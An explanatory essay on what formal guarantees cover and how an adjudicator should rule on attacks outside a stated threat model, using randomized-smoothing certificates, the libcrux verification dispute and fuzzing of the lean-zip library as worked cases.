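# Attacks outside the threat model, and whether they count against a stated guarantee

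## What a formal guarantee says and what it leaves out

A formal guarantee is a claim, usually backed by a mathematical proof, that a computer system has a certain property in every case within a specified set, under stated assumptions. Engineers have proved such guarantees for cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels and image classifiers. A guarantee covers only the inputs, machines and attackers it specifies.

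An attack can cause the harm that people wanted a guarantee to prevent and still not contradict the guarantee. Security researchers call this an attack outside the threat model, which is the statement of what an attacker can do, what they know and what they want. Whether such an attack counts as a break becomes a pressing question once someone offers a bounty, a payment to whoever breaks a stated claim. In a bounty, a claimant states the guarantee, a finder submits a break, and an adjudicator decides whether the break counts.

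Passing tests does not show that a system is safe in every case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) defines a safe program as one for which no exploit exists, so a single exploit refutes a claim of safety, but no finite list of passed tests can prove it. A formal proof can, but some risk then shifts to other places, such as the definitions or the model of the deployed system.

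### The parts of a guarantee

Guarantees differ a great deal in their mathematics, but most of them fit one sentence:

> For every input in a set S, under assumptions A, system M has property P.

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes a formal guarantee as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P when it runs in the environment described by E. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verification tool that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a case that satisfies every assumption of the guarantee but violates its property. A case that also violates an assumption is not a counterexample, however much damage it does.

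In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. They explain their method using a small routine called reduce, which computes the remainder when a number x is divided by Q = 3,329. Their theorem requires x to be smaller than 2Q. So S is the whole numbers from 0 to 6,657, M is the routine, and P is that it finishes without crashing and returns the right remainder. The theorem does not cover x = 7,000, although the routine happens to return the right remainder (342). When x is above roughly 14 trillion, an intermediate product no longer fits into 64 bits and the routine fails. That failure does not contradict the theorem, but it would matter a great deal to a programmer who believed that reduce worked for all numbers.

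A computer can check the proof, but Ho and colleagues leave human reviewers to judge whether the formal specification is right, whether the properties proved are the right ones, and what the results rely on without proof.

The specification is the formal text of P. It is easy to write for a remainder. Seshia and colleagues consider it hard, and in some cases perhaps impossible, to write for components like the part of a self-driving car that tells people from other objects. They advise specifying the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving, which does not require a definition of "person". Even a flawless proof can prove the wrong P, though. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that AI agents attach cryptographic proofs to their actions, and adds that such a proof establishes that an action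 met the formal specification, which may still be wrong. A specification gap exists when the text of P allows a harm that the guarantee was meant to exclude.

The list of assumptions A tends to be longer than a newcomer would expect. Many of them concern the trusted base, the software, hardware and axioms that a proof assumes to be correct. Ho and colleagues list, among other things, the Rust compiler, the two tools that translate Rust code for the Lean proof checker, the core of Lean itself, and their own transcriptions of hardware manuals. They proved that the code computes the right values but left out side channels, so an observer who can time the code precisely could still learn something about the key. The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a similar list for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. It includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on ARM processors, about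 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the good behaviour of any device that writes to memory directly.

The seL4 developers report no functional-correctness defects in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished that proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. One kernel is a small sample, but anyone running a bounty on a verified system should probably expect most of the good submissions to expose faults in A.

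The threat model is the part of A that concerns the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they argue that without a threat model, a claimed defence is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. No defence survives an attacker with no limits, who can flip bits in the model's memory or swap the picture for another. Once the limits are written down, an experiment could prove the claim false. For the attacker's knowledge, they follow the custom in cryptography of assuming that the attacker knows the whole design and letting the defender keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key.

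*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of the same form for advanced AI systems. In this scheme, much of A is a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and the guarantee holds only relative to that description.

### Lp balls and local robustness

Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can change an image classifier's answer, from panda to gibbon in a classic example. A guarantee against this has to state, as a number, the largest change it covers.

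Treat a picture as a list of n numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change to the picture is another list, v, and a norm measures its size:

‖v‖p = (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows it approaches the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one number. The Lp ball of radius ε around a picture x contains every picture within distance ε of x. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define a model F as ε-locally robust at x if

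F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε.

A certificate is a guarantee that, for one input, no change within a given distance alters the model's answer. The changes it covers form the perturbation set, here called the ball.

Real attackers have no reason to stay inside an Lp ball. People want a model to give the same answer to pictures that look the same, and Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can state this requirement in a form that can be proved. A second neural network could judge whether two pictures look the same, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once. The ball is therefore a rough stand-in for the requirement. Viewers still see the same object after it turns a few degrees, though the turn usually moves the picture far outside a small ball. Carlini and colleagues call the Lp threat model highly limited, but they defend it as a minimum because a model that fails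 inside the ball will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

### Randomized smoothing, with numbers

Randomized smoothing can produce L2 certificates for almost any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius it can support. Given a classifier f and an image x, the method makes many copies of x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies, and returns the most frequent answer. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer this vote would give if there were no sampling error.

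Let pA be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote. If pA is above one half, g gives the same answer for every picture at an L2 distance of less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

from x. Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is the point with 90% of a bell curve below it.

An attacker who shifts the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues look for the f that would lose the most votes in the shift, among all those that give the winner a share of at least pA at x. It is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Under it the winner keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. Because this is the worst case, the theorem needs no assumption about how f works inside.

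If σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. After a change of length 0.3, the winning class still has at least 75% of the vote, and at 0.64 it has at least a tie. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, an attacker staying within this radius can change one brightness value by 163 steps, or a thousand values by 5 steps each.

The certificate does not cover even a change of lighting that hardly anyone would see. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and brightening every one of them by a single step is a change of length 1.52, more than twice R. The brightened picture may well get the same answer as before, but the vote shares at x cannot guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any change longer than R, some f with the same vote shares at x gives a smoothed classifier whose answer flips.

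The guarantee is also probabilistic. Nobody can compute g exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it, using 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to put a lower bound on its share. They set the bound so that a certified radius is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%, and the procedure abstains if the bound is not above one half. To reach pA = 0.9, about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies have to agree. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation this takes, gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images. The guarantee allows an average of up to 50 false certificates in 50,000, so refuting it requires showing an error rate above 0.1%, not just finding one false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026) rejects smoothing for security-critical uses because its guarantee is probabilistic, and extends deterministic certificates to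 models with a billion parameters.

A certificate also doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that it only bounds the distance to the nearest picture with a different answer. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and gives one class 75% of the vote everywhere. Every picture then gets a certificate, with a radius of 0.34 if σ is 0.5, and most of the answers are wrong. For the same reason, an attacker can construct a misclassified picture with a valid certificate, known as a spoofed certificate.

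### The letter of a claim and its purpose

An adjudicator has to decide whether a submitted break shows that the stated guarantee is false, and whether it defeats the purpose for which people rely on that guarantee.

Suppose a company sells airports software that reads X-ray pictures of baggage, and the airports use it to keep knives off planes. The software issues deterministic certificates, and the company guarantees that no change to a picture of L2 length below 0.64 alters a certified answer. Ana scans a bag and gets the certified answer "knife". She turns the knife on its edge and scans the bag again, and the software answers "umbrella". The two pictures are much further apart than 0.64, so the guarantee still holds, but the knife gets on the plane. Ben then finds a change of length 0.5 that turns a certified "umbrella" into "walking stick". This disproves the guarantee, but airports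 have no reason to care because neither object is a knife.

Carlini and colleagues hold attacks to the letter of the claim. If a defence claims to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack has to stay within that limit, and success under a different norm "is not a break of the defense". They still call such results important and useful, because these can show that the defence has limited value in practice. Cullen and colleagues worry that words like "certified" and "guarantee" suggest general protection, and that a deployer who believes in it may see no need for other safeguards. These positions don't really conflict, since the airports have a serious problem even though Ana has not broken the company's claim.

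A guarantee's purpose is seldom clear from its formula. Wing gives the example of a model that recognises cars. On the road, it should give the same answer whether or not a car is dented, but on a factory's quality-control line, a dent should change its answer. An adjudicator who has only the specification cannot tell which use the buyer had in mind.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed how a true guarantee can fail its purpose. They studied cryptographic audits, in which a company proves that its secret model reaches a required accuracy on an auditor's data. Knowing that data in advance, they forged training data so that a model honestly trained on it scored above 99% in the audit and below 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. The cryptographic proof was valid, but it covered only the audit data, whereas a hospital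 or an insurer needs the model to be accurate on new patients or claims. They judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable, though they do not consider the earlier cryptography broken on a technical level.

A bounty adjudicator has to decide whom to pay. One who considers only the letter of the guarantee pays Ben but not Ana, who then has little reason to report the next attack she finds before someone uses it against an airport. One who considers only the purpose makes the company pay for a harm it never undertook to prevent, which gives others who state guarantees a reason to offer smaller bounties or none. The ruling also affects reputations. If the adjudicator calls Ana's attack a break, readers will suspect an error in a proof that has none, but if the ruling is only "not broken", an airport may conclude that its scanners are safe.

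The ruling also affects other people's later work. Ho and colleagues store the theorem about reduce in a database, so that proofs about other routines can use it without going back to the code. If the theorem were false, every proof that relies on it would be in doubt, whereas if a programmer had called reduce on numbers that were too large, those proofs would stand and one program would need repair. People who depend on a claim need to know which of these has happened. "Broken" and "not broken" are not enough to distinguish them, so the ruling needs three possible verdicts: "claim refuted", "claim stands, gap found" and "claim stands, no gap".

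## Deciding which text states the guarantee

An adjudicator can't choose among these verdicts without knowing what was claimed, and a claimant has usually stated the claim several times in different words. A verified library comes with theorems for a proof checker, documentation for programmers on which parts have proofs, and advertising. The adjudicator should collect every statement as it stood on the day the finder submitted the break, check that someone ran the proof, note where the statements conflict, and write the claim in one sentence that both sides could accept. The wording is better settled before a bounty opens, because afterwards each side knows which version would help it win.

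A 2026 dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen (CE Labs in some sources), involved nearly all of these points. Libcrux implements ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a scheme for digital signatures. NIST, the US standards institute, published both standards in 2024 to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal use the ML-KEM code, according to *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, a set of slides by Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist. Cryspen's critic, Nadim Kobeissi of the consultancy Symbolic Software, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a sister library, hpke-rs, in *Verification Theatre* (2026). Nine are in unverified code and four are in specifications and proofs.

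### What Cryspen said it had proved

The shortest statement of the guarantee is the tagline on libcrux's documentation page, "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". It names no property, so it is hard to say what would refute it. Kiefer and Bhargavan (2024) were more specific in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography*, writing that Cryspen's implementations of the new algorithms "are verified to be panic free, functionally correct, and secret independent". Their sentence makes no exception for any module. Panic-free code never aborts with an error, and secret-independent code is code in which secret data does not affect which steps are taken.

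Elsewhere Cryspen claimed less. *Contributing*, its guide for outside programmers, states, "Most of the code in libcrux is formally verified," and refers readers to each package for its status. In *libcrux*, the library's overview, Cryspen uses a badge to mark the packages in which "most (or all)" of the default code has proofs. It also warns there that libcrux is a pre-release and that nobody has verified the compiled programs against side channels. The most detailed statements are in the repository, where a status file rates the ML-KEM code module by module and build files determine which proofs the checker examines.

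The choice among these texts can decide whether a flaw counts against the guarantee. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) recounts that the build file listed 27 ML-DSA modules as verified, mostly arithmetic and encoding. The list left out the top-level code for signing, checking signatures and generating keys, where Kobeissi found a faulty check. At the smallest ML-DSA size, a verifier must reject a signature if any number in one part of it reaches 130,994 in absolute value. A programmer had doubled a constant, which raised the limit to 262,066. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. The fault contradicts a claim that the code is "functionally correct", but it does not contradict the build file, which did not list that code as verified.

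Kiefer and Bhargavan published their sentence in August 2024, before a Cryspen developer introduced the faulty check in January 2025, so Cryspen could fairly say that the sentence described the earlier code. But readers don't usually take publicity to cover only the code that existed when it was published. Bernstein (2026), in *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, quotes the 2024 wording beside this bug and a second one in ML-DSA, as the claim that the bugs undermine. He is an outside cryptographer allied with neither side in this dispute, and he doesn't count the two bugs as severe, because neither is reported to let an attacker forge a signature on a new message.

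The adjudicator should copy a claim from the claimant's own pages, not from an opponent's account of them. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the post that opened the dispute, first uses "free of bugs" as its own paraphrase of Cryspen's advertising, but later puts the same words in quotation marks and attributes them to Cryspen. Both companies sell security services, and their posts reflect that commercial interest.

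The security advisories leave little doubt that the bugs in unverified code were real. The worst was in hpke-rs, which numbers its messages with a counter to avoid encrypting two with the same one-time value. The counter returned to zero after 2³² operations, about 4.3 billion. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in the Rust community's vulnerability database, rates the bug 9.3 out of 10 but notes that it affects only programs that encrypt a very large number of messages in one session. Cryspen's own advisories, *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) and *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* (2026), credit Kobeissi with several of the reports.

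The two sides also argued about conduct, which does not affect whether the guarantee was true. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then merged copies of them. Cryspen's *Security Policy* warns that the company will close reports that do not follow its procedure.

### Whether anyone had run the proofs

On 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi's first post, Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He argued that verification removes whole classes of error from the code it covers, and that in his experience the remaining bugs turn up in the unverified code around it, such as platform-specific code and wrappers. Several had recently turned up in libcrux, including one he had introduced himself. But "no bugs have been found in the verified code", he wrote, and any proposed change "must reverify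 all the code before being merged". Kobeissi replied the same day in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which presented three bugs.

The simplest of the three is a false lemma. One libcrux routine unpacks 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, and its correctness proof relies on a lemma about how large the results can be. The lemma should give a bound of 12 bits but gives 1 bit, which would mean every result is 0 or 1. Kobeissi thinks a developer copied the lemma from the routine for 1-bit numbers and forgot to change the bound.

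A proof checker should reject such a lemma, but this one never checked it. Cryspen uses F*, a language in which programmers attach logical conditions to code and an automatic solver tries to prove them. A developer can tell F* to admit a module, which means accepting its conditions without running the solver on them. Libcrux's build file lists slow modules and admits all of them unless someone turns on a particular option. Kobeissi searched the repository and found no script or automated test that turned it on.

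Cryspen's three statements about the module with the false lemma were conflicting. The module was on the slow list, the status file marked it "yes" for correctness, and a comment at the top of its source code gave the status as "Lax", meaning that F* skips the solver's proofs.

Bhargavan may well have been sincere about reverifying everything, but an automated test can run F* on every module and report success even if F* admits half of them without proof. An adjudicator should therefore ask for the log of a full run with nothing admitted. Better still, the adjudicator can take a fresh copy of the exact version, run F* with every proof switched on, and search the files for every place where a developer assumed something instead of proving it.

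That search has to include axioms, as Kobeissi's fourth specification error shows. Cryspen's proofs for fast Intel code rely on an F* description of how the processor multiplies two numbers, x and y, but the description returns x times x. Real processors multiply correctly, so the running code was unaffected. The developers had hidden this definition from the solver and supplied the properties of multiplication separately, as axioms. One axiom, which says that multiplying by a power of two shifts the binary digits to the left, contradicts the definition. With x = 3 and y = 2, the axiom requires 6 and the definition gives 9.

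A checker can in principle prove anything from contradictory premises, and Symbolic Software calls every proof built on them unsound. That may overstate the practical damage, because the solver received only the axioms, which Symbolic Software itself says describe correct multiplication. Still, nobody can know which proofs still hold until someone repairs the definition and runs them again.

A later bug requires the same check. In May 2026, RustSec (2026) reported that the fast Intel version of libcrux's ML-DSA could accept an invalid signature under a maliciously generated key. Whether Bhargavan's sentence was still true after that depends on whether F* had checked or admitted the faulty function in the affected release. An adjudicator would have to establish this from that release's build files.

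Even a complete run proves something only about the program given to the checker. With Cryspen's tool hax, that program is an F* translation of the Rust code. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) built five examples that compile, pass functional tests and go through the translation without a warning, yet contain a security flaw.

Other projects have made their proofs easier to check. Apple published the proofs and verification tools for its ML-KEM and ML-DSA code so that outsiders can repeat the analysis, according to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026). In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's library. They state that a reader has to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which underlie 6.5 million lines of proof, so a finder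 with limited time would start with those 26,000 lines.

Adjudicators will probably see many more such claims, since AI has made proofs much easier to write. Verified Garbage (November 2026) announced a cryptographic library written entirely by language models, with formally verified algorithms for six processor architectures.

### A wrong specification behind correct code

Kobeissi's two other findings of 12 February concern the ML-KEM specification itself. ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and saves space by rounding them to a few bits. Decompression turns a d-bit number x back into one on the full scale. The standard defines the result as 3,329 · x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. Whole-number division on a computer rounds down, so a programmer adds half the divisor first:

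(3329 · x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.

Cryspen's specification adds 1,664 where the standard adds 2^(d−1). That constant is right for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and someone apparently used it for decompression too. For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives (0 + 1) / 2, which rounds down to 0, while the specification gives (0 + 1,664) / 2 = 832. For x = 1, the standard gives 1,665 and the specification gives 2,496.

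A program that followed this specification would garble its messages. ML-KEM uses d = 1 to encode the bits of a message as 0 and 1,665, and encryption then adds small random errors to these numbers. The numbers wrap around at 3,329 like hours on a clock, so 0 and 1,665 are on opposite sides, and decryption can tell which of them a slightly altered number came from. Under Cryspen's compression formula, every number from 833 to 2,496 decodes as 1 and the rest as 0. The wrong constant would put both encoded bits at the edge of their ranges, where an error of +1 is enough to flip either one.

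Kobeissi's post also slightly overstates the case by claiming that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for each d that ML-KEM uses. They disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

The second error is that the specification omits a step in encryption for one of the two parts of the ciphertext. ML-KEM converts polynomials to another form to multiply them quickly, and it has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification leaves out the conversion back. Symbolic Software confirms that the running Rust code handles both the rounding and the conversion correctly, so no user got a wrong key from either error.

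The errors in the specification matter even though the code is correct. If the code returns 0 and the specification requires 832, the code does not meet the specification, and a sound checker can't have proved that it does. A wrong specification behind correct code is therefore good evidence that nobody finished the proof connecting them. Kobeissi found that the build file admitted (accepted without proof) the module in which F* would have compared the two, although Cryspen had marked the module "yes" for correctness in the status file. If the code had contained the same error as the specification, the proof could have succeeded, and the theorem would have been valid even though users' encryption was broken.

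Cryspen's sentence can be defended if it is read literally. A specification is not code, and F* had not verified the modules in question, so Kobeissi had found no bug in verified code. But Bhargavan himself doesn't keep specification errors separate from bugs. In the same post, he writes that HACL*, an older verified library he helped build, "has had several bugs", and he counts two errors in its specifications among them. Defending the sentence on the ground that F* had not verified the modules means conceding that the status file was wrong.

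Kobeissi has a similar difficulty. He says the four errors are in "formally verified specification and proof code", but much of his evidence is that F* never verified the modules that would have exposed them. Each side has one argument that requires those modules to count as verified and another that requires them to count as unverified.

Splitting the claim in two removes the difficulty. The first claim is that the code computes what the standard prescribes, and the specification errors do not affect that claim. The second is that a machine has checked a proof of the first, and this is false for the modules that F* admitted. Someone who only runs the software today may care mostly about the first claim. Anyone who plans to change the code and rely on F* to catch mistakes needs the second, as does a buyer who paid extra for verified software.

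### Putting the claim in one sentence

The parties were closer on the substance than their tone suggests. Symbolic Software proposed, as an honest description of libcrux, that Cryspen had verified portions of its Rust code against certain properties, and that real security also depends on compilers, processors and much else. Bhargavan wrote that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules and that users have to trust the Rust compiler, hax and F*. Both could probably have signed something like this:

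> F* has checked, with nothing admitted, that every function in the modules on list L of libcrux version V runs without crashing and returns the value that Cryspen's specification gives, for every input that meets the function's stated conditions. This result depends on hax, F*, the Rust compiler and the listed axioms being correct.

Agreeing on the form does not settle list L, and the status file and the build file give different lists. The sentence also leaves open who is responsible for the match between Cryspen's specification and the NIST standard. No machine can check that match, because the standard is written for human readers. If the match is an assumption, a wrong rounding constant violates the assumption and cannot refute the claim, but it does refute the claim if Cryspen vouches for the match as part of the property. For a bounty, the claimant should vouch for the match, because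 customers want ML-KEM and have no use for a proof about some other function. Finders would then also have a reason to read the specification, where proofs give the least protection.

The table applies the three verdicts to two of Kobeissi's findings under different choices of text.

| Text that states the claim | Wrong rounding constant in the ML-KEM specification | Signature check in ML-DSA that never rejects |
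|---|---|---|
| The 2024 publicity, read as "the current code is functionally correct" | Claim stands, gap found | Claim refuted |
| The ML-KEM status file, read as "F* has proved every module marked yes" | Claim refuted | Not covered, since the claim is about ML-KEM |
| The build files, read as "F* has proved every module that it does not admit" | Claim stands, gap found | Claim stands, gap found |

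The rounding constant counts as a gap even where the claim stands, because code that returned 832 would satisfy the specification.

### Who should bear the cost of ambiguity

Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, and there is a good case for treating those who claim a guarantee the same way. Cryspen wrote all the conflicting texts and could have corrected any of them in minutes. A finder can only guess which one Cryspen will later stand by. Most users cannot read F*, so they rely on the short version. Bhargavan wrote that he had learned to resist simplifying the guarantees for a larger audience, and that Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation that week.

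The rule does harm if it applies to slogans. If the tagline counts as the guarantee, a crash in any unverified wrapper refutes it, and a finder who has read the status file can collect a reward for a bug that Cryspen never claimed to have excluded. Claimants would then publish less about what they had proved. A slogan also lacks nearly everything a testable claim needs, including a specific property.

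Holding finders strictly to the technical text can make "no bugs in the verified code" a claim that no mismatch between code and specification could refute. Suppose "verified" means whatever the checker really proved. Whenever a finder shows that a module departs from its specification, the claimant can reply that the proof must have been incomplete, so the module was never verified. If the checker is sound, that reply will always be correct. The claimant therefore has to settle the list of verified modules before anyone starts looking for bugs, and has to answer for every module on it.

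A workable rule is to let technical documentation override publicity if it was public when the finder began, and to resolve conflicts within that documentation against the claimant. Publicity would count only where no technical statement exists. Under this rule, Cryspen's claim for ML-KEM is the one in the status file, because a programmer who read "yes" there had no reason to look for an exception in a build file. The false lemma and the wrong rounding constant then refute the claim that F* had proved those modules correct. The verdict on the ML-DSA signature check is "claim stands, gap found", unless Cryspen had also marked that module as verified somewhere.

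A customer who read only the 2024 sentence and deployed ML-DSA because of it would have been misled, and a ruling on the technical text does nothing to correct that. Whoever runs a bounty can reduce the problem by printing the one-sentence claim, with its list of modules, at the top of the bounty page and barring the claimant from using broader wording elsewhere while the bounty runs.

Kobeissi's comparison of libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library suggests that this is a reasonable request. He sorts how errors escape verification into five types of boundary failure, and reports that the same types arise in both projects. The projects differ considerably in how they manage these failures: how systematically they document what has proofs, whether their automated tests run the proofs, and how clearly they tell users where the proofs end. A claimant may be unable to verify everything,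 but can still keep the status file consistent with the build file.

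## Finding which part of the guarantee failed

Once both sides accept a one-sentence claim, the adjudicator can check a submitted break against each part of it. Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter Computer Things, sorts failures of verified code into invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions. An adjudicator needs to sort breaks in much the same way, by asking questions in a fixed order that ends in a verdict.

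### Four questions and three verdicts

1. Does the break reproduce? Someone other than the finder should get the same result on the version that the claim names.
2. Does the case satisfy every stated assumption and violate the stated property? If it does both, it is a counterexample.
3. If it is not a counterexample, which part of the guarantee gave way? It can be the input set, the trusted base, the proof checker or a property that nobody stated.
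4. Did people rely on the guarantee to exclude this harm?

The verdict is "claim refuted" if the case is a counterexample, because the guarantee is then false as written. It is "claim stands, gap found" if the guarantee is true as written but a harm that people relied on it to exclude has happened. Every other submission gets "claim stands, no gap", including one that nobody can reproduce after the finder has had a fair chance to supply the missing details.

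The routine `reduce`, whose theorem covers the numbers from 0 to 6,657, can fail in each of these ways. If it returns a wrong remainder for 20 trillion, the theorem covered too few inputs for what the programmer wanted. If a faulty compiler makes it fail on 5,000, the fault is in the trusted base. Floating-point attacks on neural-network verifiers are failures of the same kind, because they exploit rounding that the proof ignored. If Lean had accepted an invalid proof of the theorem, the fault would be in the checker. And if an observer learns part of a key by timing the routine, the harm comes through timing, which the stated guarantee didn't cover.

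Only the assumptions that the claimant published before the finder began work should count, as with a list of verified modules. Otherwise the claimant could blame the compiler, the processor or the memory for any real failure on a covered input. A claimant who promises that a compiled program works, and doesn't list the compiler as an assumption, has vouched for the compiler too.

If the checker has a bug, it may have accepted a false theorem, so the adjudicator should run the claimant's proof again on a repaired checker. If the proof passes, the claim stands. If it fails, the theorem is unproved, and a claimant who promised a machine-checked proof has to accept "claim refuted" even if the program works.

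### What was proved about lean-zip

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs, and its kernel is the small program that checks every step of them. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, had an AI agent rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove the result correct. The outcome, lean-zip, made news because the agent was an ordinary Claude model with little human guidance. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, gave the main theorem, which in words is:

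> For every array of fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level, compressing the array and decompressing the result returns the original array.

De Moura calls the size limit an artifact of how the AI built the proof. Lean requires a guarantee that a function finishes, and one way to provide it is to give the function a fixed budget of steps, known as fuel. The AI limited the input to a size for which the fuel was certain to be enough. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed this limit. By June, the theorem shown in slides from Lean (2026) had a different limit. The caller now chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem covers every array up to that size.

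The first theorem would thus not cover a two-gigabyte file that came back altered. The second would, if the caller had set the maximum high enough. An adjudicator who used the theorem from the June slides to judge an April submission could therefore reach the wrong verdict.

### Ruling on the lean-zip finds

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of altered inputs to try to make it fail. According to the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the testing would not learn that the code had proofs and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib.

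After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. It had also found a way to crash lean-zip with a small file, but no memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, given how many memory bugs compression programs have had, but it is only indirect evidence about the theorem. The fuzzers and their companion tools detect crashes and memory errors, so they would have missed a file that came back from decompression with one byte changed. To refute the theorem, a finder would have to compress files, decompress them and compare the results with the originals.

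The heap overflow comes from an integer overflow in the runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, computing the sum in 64 bits. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit value, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, but the program can read up to n bytes into them, overwriting adjacent memory. A 156-byte ZIP archive can trigger this because its header can declare any size for the compressed data.

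The overflow is easy to reproduce, since Gopinathan also triggered it with a five-line Lean program that doesn't use lean-zip. But it isn't a counterexample to the theorem, which covers data that lean-zip itself compressed, because an attacker wrote this archive by hand. Arrays below one gigabyte are also far too small to make the sum wrap around. The failure was in the trusted base, and people who choose a verified compression library surely do so partly to avoid memory corruption, so the verdict is "claim stands, gap found".

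Some of the argument about this find came from confusion about what the trusted base includes. Gopinathan writes that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct, whereas de Moura says one has to trust only a small kernel. They are answering different questions. Someone who asks whether the theorem is true needs to trust the kernel and whatever runs it. Someone who runs the compiled program also needs the compiler and the runtime to carry out the Lean definitions faithfully. Anyone who states a guarantee for people who run the program should list both sets of assumptions.

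The crash comes from the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. It reads a size from the header and requests that much memory without first comparing the number with the size of the file. If the number is several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and stops. The ordinary unzip program checks the number first. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip, even in the original code, so no stated property covers the crash. The verdict is again "claim stands, gap found". The crash counts as a gap because a library that opens files from strangers should not crash on a bad one.

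Gopinathan compares this with a test published in 2011 of the verified C compiler CompCert, which found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

The two bugs need repairs in different places, which helps an adjudicator tell them apart even though both depend on the same unchecked number. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1 (2026-04-14)* (2026) records a fix in the runtime, which now reports that it is out of memory when the sum would wrap around. That fix protects every Lean program from the overflow, but lean-zip still needs a check that rejects false sizes. That check alone would have blocked this route to the overflow but left every other Lean program exposed.

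### The complaint about the title

Many readers thought the title of Gopinathan's post overstated its findings. In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), the commenter ctmnt pointed out that Gopinathan had found no errors in the proven code and had admitted this near the end of the post. Another commenter, crvdgc, thought the phrase "this program" was the problem. If it means the compression algorithm, there was no bug, but if it includes the runtime and the archive reader, Lean had not proved it correct.

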